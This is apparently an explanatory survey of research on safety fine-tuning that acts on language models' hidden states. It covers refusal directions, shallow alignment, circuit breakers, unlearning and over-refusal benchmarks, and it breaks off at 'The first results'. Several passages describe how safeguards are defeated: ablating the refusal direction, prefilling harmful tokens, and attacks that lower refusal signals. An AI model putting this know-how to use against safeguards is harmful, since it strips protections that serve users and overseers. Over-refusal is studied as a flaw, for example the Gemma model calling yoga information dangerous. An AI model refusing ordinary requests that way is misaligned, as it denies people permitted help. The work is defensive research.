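# Safety fine-tuning that reshapes how language models represent harmful and benign prompts

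## How chat models learn to refuse, and what it means to change their internal states

A chat model is a language model, a neural network that continues text, which a developer has trained further to answer users' requests. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a robbery, usually by using examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried applying part of the training objective to the network's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a request. They want harmful requests to produce states that lead the model to refuse or break off its answer, and harmless requests to produce the same states as before this training. It is still unclear whether this makes a model safer than ordinary refusal training does without making it less helpful, and whether the added safety is more than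 superficial.

### From a request to the first word of the answer

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, follow one harmful request, for instructions on robbing a bank, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model whose weights Meta has released. The software splits the request into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and wraps them in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, and each of its 32 layers updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or representation, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

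By the request's last token, the model has the whole request in context. The template's last token (a line break, in Llama) comes a few marker tokens later. There the model turns the final layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which it uses to produce the first token of its answer. It then adds each new token to the input and repeats the computation for the next one. For the bank robbery request, the answer begins "I can't fulfill that request." The first step matters a good deal because an answer that opens with a refusal usually remains a refusal. In five models that *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined, the probability of opening with a refusal was between 0.52 and 0.92 before any further training, and refusal words appeared among the internal predictions in the later layers.

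This literature uses the term "borderline prompt" for a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in words or topic. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, give the example "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?" Such a prompt's hidden states lie close to those of harmful requests, and models sometimes refuse it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, translated the hidden states at the last input token back into words, layer by layer, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Ordinary harmless prompts produced words like "sure" and "glad", malicious ones produced "sorry" and "unfortunately", and borderline prompts produced both kinds. A modest change in training could plausibly determine whether the model answers or refuses a borderline prompt.

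Researchers often check what a hidden state carries with a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in the state by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Suppose states had only two numbers, and a probe had the weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.2. The state (3, 1) would score 0.7 and be labeled harmful, while the state (1, 2) would score −1.3 and be labeled harmless. Cao and colleagues fitted probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on 288 others of each kind. At the request's last token, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every chat model they started from. They caution that any probe shows what the states carry, which may differ from what the model uses.

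Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model's internal states at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model complies. At the last token of the chat template, they cluster by whether the model accepts or refuses. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, and training can in principle change either the representation of harm or the refusal behavior without changing the other.

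### Training on refusals

The simplest form of refusal fine-tuning is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights so that each token of the refusal becomes more probable. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request, yₜ is the refusal's token number t and π is the probability that the model assigns. If the model gives the opening "I" a probability of 0.2, that token contributes 1.61 to the loss; at 0.9 it contributes 0.11. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) credits safety fine-tuning with blocking over 95% of unsafe prompts on benchmarks such as WildGuardTest, and notes the side effect that models begin to decline harmless requests too. Meta's developers tried to limit this by adding borderline prompts with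 helpful answers, as they describe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Their 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter ones to reach comparable safety.

Training by preference uses two answers to each request, a chosen one and a rejected one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on such comparisons and then train the chat model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without the reward model. Their method, DPO, compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference copy, π_ref:

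L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Here y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In safety training, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 5. With β at 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss drops to 0.31.

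The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its reference model. The underlying objective subtracts β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the reference model's. Suppose the reference model opens its answer to the meth question with "Meth" 80% of the time and with "I" (for "I can't") 20% of the time, while the trained model uses each 50% of the time. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. It would be zero if the two models' probabilities matched. In DPO, this constraint acts through the prompts in the preference data, so training only on harmful requests does not directly keep the model's answer to the meth question close to the reference model's.

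Neither the SFT loss nor the DPO loss has a term for the hidden states. Training changes the hidden states because it changes the weights that produce them, but any internal arrangement that gives the same probabilities gives the same loss. SFT on refusals also does not specify what the model should do once an answer has begun with compliance. DPO provides some training signal for this case because its loss includes the harmful answer. However, the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a drop of 10 at the first token lowers the loss exactly as much as a drop of 10 spread over a hundred tokens. A low loss is therefore compatible with shallow alignment, in which safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, and with refusals that depend on a single refusal direction in hidden-state space.

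### Adding a loss on hidden states

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, give the main argument for changing a model's internal states. They argue that supervising outputs creates refusal states near the start of an answer but leaves the harmful states in place, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. A representation-level loss acts on those states directly. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model, runs the same text through both copies and compares their hidden states at chosen layers. One term of the loss rewards changes in the states on harmful text, while another, the retain loss, penalises any change on benign text.

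Most methods of this kind measure change in one of two ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two states match, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. To compute it, one multiplies the states number by number, adds the products and divides the sum by both lengths. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) that gives (−12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two points. The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 and an L2 distance of 5, since they point the same way but one is twice as long. Cosine similarity suits harmful prompts, because the goal is to give their states a new direction, and L2 distance suits benign prompts, because their states should not change at all. If the bank-robbery state moves from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) while the meth state drifts from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5), the cosine similarity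 in the harmful term is 0 and the retain loss is 0.5 because of the drift.

Such a loss can act at every token of a harmful answer, including the middle, where training on refusal text has no effect. It also explicitly keeps the model's internal states on harmless requests close to what they were, provided that the trainer puts the right requests in the retain data. A retain set of everyday chat may do little to preserve the model's response to the meth question. Changing the direction of the states also doesn't by itself produce a readable refusal, and a model whose states have moved somewhere unfamiliar may produce nonsense.

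Researchers usually make these changes through low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights frozen and add a small trainable correction to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter builds its correction from two smaller matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. LoRA is only a way of updating weights, so people also use it with text losses, and a single objective can combine these with losses on hidden states. *HARC* (2026) uses LoRA to train on cosine terms on hidden states, a KL term on benign inputs and ordinary imitation of refusals. The KL term has the largest weight, on the grounds that fine-tuning damages general ability most easily.

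### Origins in representation engineering and unlearning

The idea grew out of attempts to read and steer models' internal states. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed studying hidden states rather than single neurons or circuits. From 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions, they extracted a direction in Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, that separated new harmful instructions from benign ones with over 90% accuracy. The accuracy held under attacks that got the model to comply, so the failure occurred somewhere after the model recognized the harm.

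They then tried activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, without changing its weights. Unsteered, Vicuna refused 65% of harmful instructions under a hand-written attack and 16% under an automatically generated one. Adding the harmfulness direction raised these figures to 78% and 81%. But it also made the model less helpful, as the share of harmless instructions it followed with no attack fell from 94% to 86%. With a conditional version, which amplified whichever side of the direction a state already lay on, the model refused 84% and 83% of harmful instructions under the two attacks and followed 88% of harmless ones with no attack. They also trained low-rank adapters with a loss on hidden states to build the steering into the model, so that it required no extra computation at run time.

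This work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode high-level concepts as directions in their internal states. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) judge the evidence much stronger that some features work this way than that all do. A method that moves one direction may also disturb others.

The other precursor is unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with a method now known as RMU. On hazardous text, RMU pulls the hidden state h towards a fixed random vector u, scaled up by a constant c, with the loss ‖h − c·u‖². On ordinary text, it keeps h near its original value with a squared L2 penalty. An earlier version, CUT, instead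 moved hidden states towards those of a "novice" in the subject. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing gives 25%), while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

The average hid sharp drops in performance on virology and computer security, the ordinary subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Refusal training similarly worsens performance on borderline prompts. The researchers also acknowledged that RMU, which alters only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than remove it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests this is because RMU's updates run largely along the dominant directions of the hidden states, where later training can easily reverse them. In 2024, Zou and colleagues extended RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful answers in general with representation rerouting, the training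 method behind "circuit breakers".

### How researchers judge a method

The standard measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to give an answer judged harmful. Lower is better. Helpfulness is measured by how often the model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal) and how well it performs general tasks.

A model that refuses everything has a perfect safety score. Real defences can push a model towards this, as Lu and colleagues found when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with gradient ascent, a method that makes harmful answers less probable. The success rate of one multi-turn attack fell from 76% to 38%, but refusals on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose from 5.6% to 85.3%. They conclude that a very high over-refusal rate makes the attack success rate unreliable, since the model may be rejecting requests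 indiscriminately. Tests of general ability did not reveal the problem, as the model's scores on knowledge and arithmetic moved by less than half a point. Helpfulness scores are just as misleading when read alone, because a model with no safety training can do well on them.

Similarly, a damaged model can look safe because its garbled answers are harmless. This problem matters more for methods that disturb hidden states. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for reading safety and capability scores together, and plots harmfulness against perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Cao and colleagues had their automated judges label incoherent answers separately from refusals, which many evaluations do not do.

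Two tests supply most of the harmful requests. HarmBench combines a fixed set of harmful behaviours with a range of attacks, some of which need access to the model's internals. StrongREJECT pairs forbidden requests with a grader that scores how specific and useful an answer is, so an answer that agrees to help but offers nothing usable scores low.

The older test for over-refusal is XSTest, which has 250 hand-written safe prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an example of this kind of prompt, "How to kill a python process", which is a routine computing question. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, considered XSTest too easy for newer models because Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of it properly. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones and other models screen the results. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about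 1,000, and they added 600 truly toxic prompts as a check. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting safe ones was 0.89, so most of the models achieved their safety partly through over-refusal. WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, so refusals on its requests are closer to what a typical user would meet.

Researchers usually measure general ability with MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level arithmetic word problems. Neither contains many prompts that an overcautious model would refuse, so the Qwen model could keep its scores while refusing most of the harmless prompts in PHTest.

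## Measurements inside models given ordinary refusal training

The losses used in refusal fine-tuning don't constrain a model's hidden states, so researchers have to measure what this training changes. Most of the argument for training on hidden states directly is based on these measurements. Some results are correlational, such as a probe that can detect harmfulness from a hidden state. Others are causal, where researchers changed a hidden state, a weight or an opening word and the model's answer changed as a result. Only causal results show that a model uses the property being measured.

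### The first few tokens

The idea of shallow alignment comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models of about 7 billion parameters with their base models, the versions that had only learned to continue text. For each of the 330 harmful instructions in a test set called HEx-PHI, they obtained a harmful answer from another model. They ran these answers through the chat model and the base model and computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token position k:

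D_k = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ).

The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next token much as the base model does. The comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat model also differs from its base model in other ways, including training to follow instructions.

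In a causal experiment, researchers supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as the start of answers from two base models without safety training. The share of instructions that produced harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Both models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed on standard tests merely by making a refusal's opening words more probable. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

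Conversely, when an answer already began with five harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 such tokens, 57.0% of the time. Suppressing the first harmful token is enough to make the whole answer improbable, and Qi and colleagues suggest why standard training does no more than that. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for how it would have continued one.

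Their remedy was to write such examples artificially. Each recovery example consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The training objective is

L = α · E[ −log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ],

where x′ is a benign instruction and y′ is the answer that the model originally gave to it. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. With α at 0.2 and only 256 harmful requests, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further and repeated their tests.

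| Test of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, answer begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attack success, answer begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Attack success, automatically optimized prompts (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Attack success, varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Win rate on general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 51.8% | 49.5% |

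The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, so the training's effect extended deeper into the response, as intended. The improvement against optimized prompts was much smaller than the others. Recovery training uses only text, with no loss on hidden states. It is an important alternative to representation-level methods because better training examples may provide some of the same benefits.

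### Why refusal training stays near the start

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute shallowness to training signals that shrink as a model becomes confident. They call a model's tendency to continue an answer in the way it began "autoregressive consistency". In imitation learning, the push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the opening "I" a probability of 0.2, the push is 0.8. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.95 after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is only 0.05. Training therefore changes mostly the opening, because the model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun one.

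Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both SFT and DPO, assuming that the base model is almost certain of every later token and that training takes a limited number of small steps. Their measurements support the first assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. But they count values around 0.5 as high, since ordinary text can continue in many ways, and at 0.5 their formal bound rules out very little. The theorem plausibly explains the direction of the effect but is less informative about its size.

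The same account predicts a weakness in recovery training, which teaches the model to recover only from harmful text at the start of an answer. When an answer by Llama-2-7B-Chat began with 25 harmful tokens, the attack success rate was 75.3% after further training on plain refusals and 3.8% after recovery training. When the harmful text appeared partway through a refusal instead, the rate after recovery training was 18.4% for 25 tokens and 34.3% for 100. Lyu and colleagues then trained the model to recover from harmful text placed at whichever of 32 sampled positions made the model most likely to continue it. This lowered the rates for harmful text partway through a refusal to 2.7% and 5.9%. When 100 harmful tokens came at the very start, the new method was no better than recovery training, and both had a rate of about 21%.

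Later researchers have used the token-by-token divergence to test depth. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports high divergence throughout answers to safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the change near the start. Its models write a short assessment and then a decision token that governs the rest of the answer, and the divergence peaks around that token and fades afterwards. A divergence curve shows where training changed a model's predictions, but whether a low value late in the answer is a weakness depends on how easily an attacker can get past the early decision.

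### Harm stays readable late in an answer

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Just 25 tokens cut refusal rates on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, from nearly 100% to below 10% in models that included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, kept refusing after longer openings, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. Recovery training helped, though less as the openings grew longer. After 500 harmful tokens, a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The recovery-trained model wrongly refused 12.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 14.0% for the original, so the added safety did not increase over-refusal on this rather easy test.

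The researchers then looked at hidden states during the answer. At intervals in the text, they inserted the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and they trained linear probes on the hidden states at those markers. The probes distinguished harmful conversations from benign ones with over 99.5% accuracy in many model families, and clearly outperformed probes on the last word the model had written. The hidden states for harmful and benign conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt and separated as the answer went on.

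Accuracy this high needs a control because, as Frank (2026) points out in *How Alignment Routes*, probes for politically sensitive content can reach 100% even when trained on arbitrarily shuffled labels. When tested on a category of content missing from the training data, probes trained on the real labels keep 91–100% accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fall to chance. In a similar test, the probes in *Any-Depth Alignment* were trained on one collection of conversations and worked on others.

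Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also provide causal evidence. When they let the model continue from the inserted markers, it often began to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The model evidently had usable information about harm that its output did not reflect while it was continuing its own text. This is encouraging for methods that train on hidden states, because those states already contain the distinction the methods need. It equally supports using a monitor to read the states and stop the answer, which requires no change to the model's weights.

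Some of this information seems to be present before safety training. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, separated safe from unsafe concepts with a linear classifier on one layer of pretrained models. An exploratory post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, describes adding harmfulness directions from successive training checkpoints of the open model OLMo to the finished chat model. Directions from late pretraining had modest effects, and those from any checkpoint after pretraining had much stronger ones. Models may learn the distinction during pretraining and learn to act on it in later training.

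### One refusal direction or several

If the opening words largely decide a refusal, something in the hidden states just before them should determine which words come. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it with a difference of means. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and averaged each group's hidden states at a given layer and a given token of the chat template. The candidate direction is

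r = mean of h(x) over harmful x − mean of h(x) over harmless x.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 5), with a mean of (5, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 1). The difference between the means, r, is (3, 4). Adding r to the harmless state (3, 1) gives (6, 5), which is one of the harmful states. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of a state that lies along r. This turns both (6, 5) and (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), so later layers can no longer distinguish them.

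A difference of means shows only a correlation, so the researchers tested the candidate directions, one for each layer and template token, by intervening on the model. They chose the direction that most reliably prevented refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in behavior. They repeated this in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction, the models also refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B, asked for the physical benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous.

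The effect of removing the direction varied with the model and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). After removal, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% when it had its default one. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. So in some models at least, the context can still lead the model to refuse after the direction is removed.

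Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that there is only one refusal direction. Subtracting one average from another always gives a single vector, however many directions control refusal. They instead searched for directions by gradient descent, using one loss to cause refusals when the vector is added to harmless prompts, one to prevent refusals when it is removed from harmful prompts, and a retain loss to keep harmless answers the same. They found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. A two-dimensional cone might, for example, contain every mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with no negative amounts, which covers every direction from straight right to straight up.

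Directions found by gradient descent also had fewer side effects when removed. Removing the difference-of-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing a direction found by gradient descent lowered it only to 56.7. The difference-of-means direction apparently captures something besides refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Because the layers that follow are not linear, removing one direction may change how strongly the other appears later in the network. The team therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected when the others are removed, and found several that each control refusal.

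These findings are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, who showed that one direction is enough to switch refusal off or on in many models, which doesn't rule out other directions that do the same. This matters for defenses. For example, a model trained to refuse while its known refusal direction is missing may learn to rely on another direction in the cone.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

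Directions that control refusal do not necessarily represent harm. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states cluster by harmfulness at the request's last token and by refusal at the end of the chat template. They noted, however, that a model might accept a harmful request because it mistakes the request for a harmless one, so the later clusters could still reflect judged harm. They therefore tried to separate harmfulness from refusal causally.

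Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the request's last token and a refusal direction at the template's last token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by refusals alone. They instead asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a given request could cause harm. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and they report that adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". That answer is wrong about the harm, but "No" is a word typical of refusals. The refusal direction seems to affect what the model says more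 than how it assesses the request.

This helps explain why some attacks work. On several kinds of attack prompt, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of attack prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. Harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did.

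It is less clear what the harmfulness direction measures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also computed a harm direction at the instruction's last token, and found that the identity of that token explained the readings in 71 of 75 training runs. A probe could therefore be detecting how harmful and harmless instructions in the data tend to end. Some signal remained after correcting for this. Among models trained on the same data, the corrected readings had a mean correlation of 0.74, about as high as for the refusal direction. The effect of Zhao and colleagues' intervention is also harder to explain by endings alone. Still, anyone who trains a model on such a direction should first test it on harmful and harmless requests that end the same way.

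In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) traced harmfulness and refusal through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. To keep refusal from affecting their estimate of the harmfulness direction, they switched off the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most important for refusal. For the refusal direction, they measured how switching off those heads changed the model's internal states on harmful prompts, and discounted the change that also occurred on benign ones. The two directions were nearly opposite in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In deep layers, their similarity was about that of random vectors, which are almost always close to right angles in a space of thousands of dimensions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two are structurally independent there, but Wollschläger and colleagues' argument implies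 that a right angle is not enough to show independence.

In their own intervention, recognizing harm usually led to refusal in Mistral and Qwen but not in Llama. They strengthened the harmfulness direction while the models read 100 ambiguous prompts. Llama interpreted 42% of the prompts in a harmful sense but refused only 9.5% of those, mostly answering the rest with a warning. Mistral and Qwen interpreted 74% and 96% in a harmful sense and refused over 93% of those.

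Frank looked for the components that make this connection. In four models, linear probes detected political sensitivity with 93.8–99.0% accuracy, yet one model mostly produced propaganda on the sensitive topics and another mostly gave accurate answers, so detection alone does not determine the response. Frank swapped the activity of single attention heads between sensitive and ordinary prompts in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, and identified a "gate" head in a middle layer that starts a refusal signal and later heads that amplify it. Disabling the gate weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. But in an initial test, Phi still refused all 30 requests without its gate, either because the effect was too small or because other components made up for the loss. It refused 18 of 30 when Frank intervened on 26 heads.

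### How superficial the training is

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined how refusal training changes a model's weights. They trained small models on an artificial language in which a task and its subject jointly determine whether a request is unsafe. For example, "design" is safe with "cycle" but unsafe with "bomb". They then applied SFT, DPO and unlearning, and scored each hidden state by subtracting its distance to the average safe state from its distance to the average unsafe state. With the averages from the earlier example, (5, 5) for unsafe and (2, 1) for safe, the state (3, 1) scores about 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, and a positive score marks it as safe.

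SFT, DPO and unlearning all separated safe and unsafe inputs into clusters, though SFT did so less strongly than the other two. The safe cluster kept much the same shape, while a single direction came to dominate the unsafe cluster. That direction accounted for about 62% of the unsafe cluster's spread as measured by singular values, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. The change in weights had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B showed similar clusters.

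To test causation, the researchers added varying amounts of this weight change to the original model. Larger amounts separated the clusters further. Adding more than SFT had produced made the model more robust to attacks while preserving its performance on safe inputs. Refusal fine-tuning therefore already moves the hidden states of harmful prompts and barely changes those of benign ones, at least in this artificial setting. But the weight change hardly affected successful attacks, because their hidden states resembled those of safe inputs.

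This appears to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some attack prompts still register as harmful, but the two groups measured different places. Jain and colleagues averaged states from the end of the input onwards. That is closer to where Zhao and colleagues found refusal, and where they also saw the signal fall.

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) propose that safety alignment amounts to teaching a model to choose whether to comply with a request, plus a small set of standard refusals. They attribute most of the safety behavior to 1.3–1.4% of the model's units. A compact mechanism would be consistent with both the refusal direction and the single dominant direction that Jain and colleagues found. Such a mechanism could still be strong if harmful inputs reliably trigger it.

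Other evidence for superficiality is easier to overinterpret. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off the attention heads most critical for reasoning and found that probes still classified safety with close to 100% accuracy. This shows that the model's internal states still distinguish harmful from benign prompts without those heads. The paper draws the stronger conclusion that refusals do not depend on reasoning, but the probes did not test refusal, and a model can represent a prompt as harmful and still comply.

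*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated superficial from deeper changes and found that much of the change was superficial, while the rest related to reasoning and the use of context. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that studies of selected models are compatible with the view that training alters refusals more readily than broader knowledge, but do not establish that it changes only style. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) traces superficial safety alignment to existing methods' assumption that a model will learn to judge safety implicitly while it learns to refuse. It proposes giving the model an explicit signal for that judgment instead.

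## Experiments that push harmful states away from where they were

Refusal fine-tuning mostly affects how an answer begins, and a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. In 2024, Zou and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called representation rerouting (RR). RR trains on a model's hidden states as it processes harmful text, so how an attacker got the model to start that text should matter less. Attackers can phrase a request in countless ways, but the researchers reason that the outputs worth preventing form a much better defined set, and that a trainer only has to cover those.

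### How representation rerouting works

Training uses two copies of a chat model, one frozen and one with trainable low-rank adapters. It also uses two collections of text, one harmful and one benign. For the harmful collection, the researchers had an uncensored model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, and dropped any that closely resembled HarmBench's test cases. The benign collection, or retain set, contains ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset and the prompts of XSTest. Because these models were trained on XSTest's prompts, XSTest is not an independent test of their over-refusal. For Llama-3, which already refused most harmful requests, the retain set also includes refusals.

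For Llama-3, the researchers removed the requests from the harmful training examples and kept the harmful answers. A model that refuses well may not enter the states behind a harmful answer if it reads the request first, so they left the request out to bypass the refusal. Removing the request also protects the refusal, because the loss covers the user's text as well as the assistant's, and training on the request would presumably disturb the states from which the model normally declines. The training is intended to make the model refuse a plain request in words and break down only when an attacker gets past the refusal.

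For each token of harmful text, the trainer compares the hidden state h in the frozen copy with the state h′ in the trained copy:

L_harm = ReLU( cos(h, h′) ),

where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The two copies start out identical, so the cosine similarity and the loss both start at 1. Suppose the original state is (3, 4). If training moves it to (5, 0), the similarity is 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6, and so is the loss. At (4, −3), the new state is at a right angle to the old one and the loss is 0. At (−3, −4), the exact opposite of the original, the similarity is −1, but ReLU makes the loss 0 again, so training gains nothing by pushing past a right angle. Making the state longer doesn't help either, since cosine similarity depends only on direction.

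The loss therefore pushes a harmful state away from its original direction without specifying a new one. Some of the many directions at right angles to the original may lead to a refusal and others to nonsense, but the loss is the same for both. Zou and colleagues mention that a trainer could instead aim harmful states at a refusal direction, or at the token that ends an answer, but they left this for later work.

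On benign text, the retain loss is the L2 distance between the two copies' states. The total at training step t, out of T steps, is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_harm + α(t/2T) · L_retain.

For Llama-3, the constant α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on the harmful term falls from 10 to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain term rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Starting the retain term at 0 makes little difference because the copies are still identical, so there is no drift to correct. If the harmful loss halfway through is 0.6 and a benign state has drifted by 0.5, the total is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75.

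The researchers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to the 20th. Training used batches of 16 examples and took 20 minutes on a single processor, which helps explain why so many later groups could try the method.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, compare this loss with older ones that train a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. They point out that RR compares each harmful state only with its own earlier version. It does not require harmful states to differ from benign ones or to resemble each other, so the states for two harmful requests could end up far apart.

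### The first results

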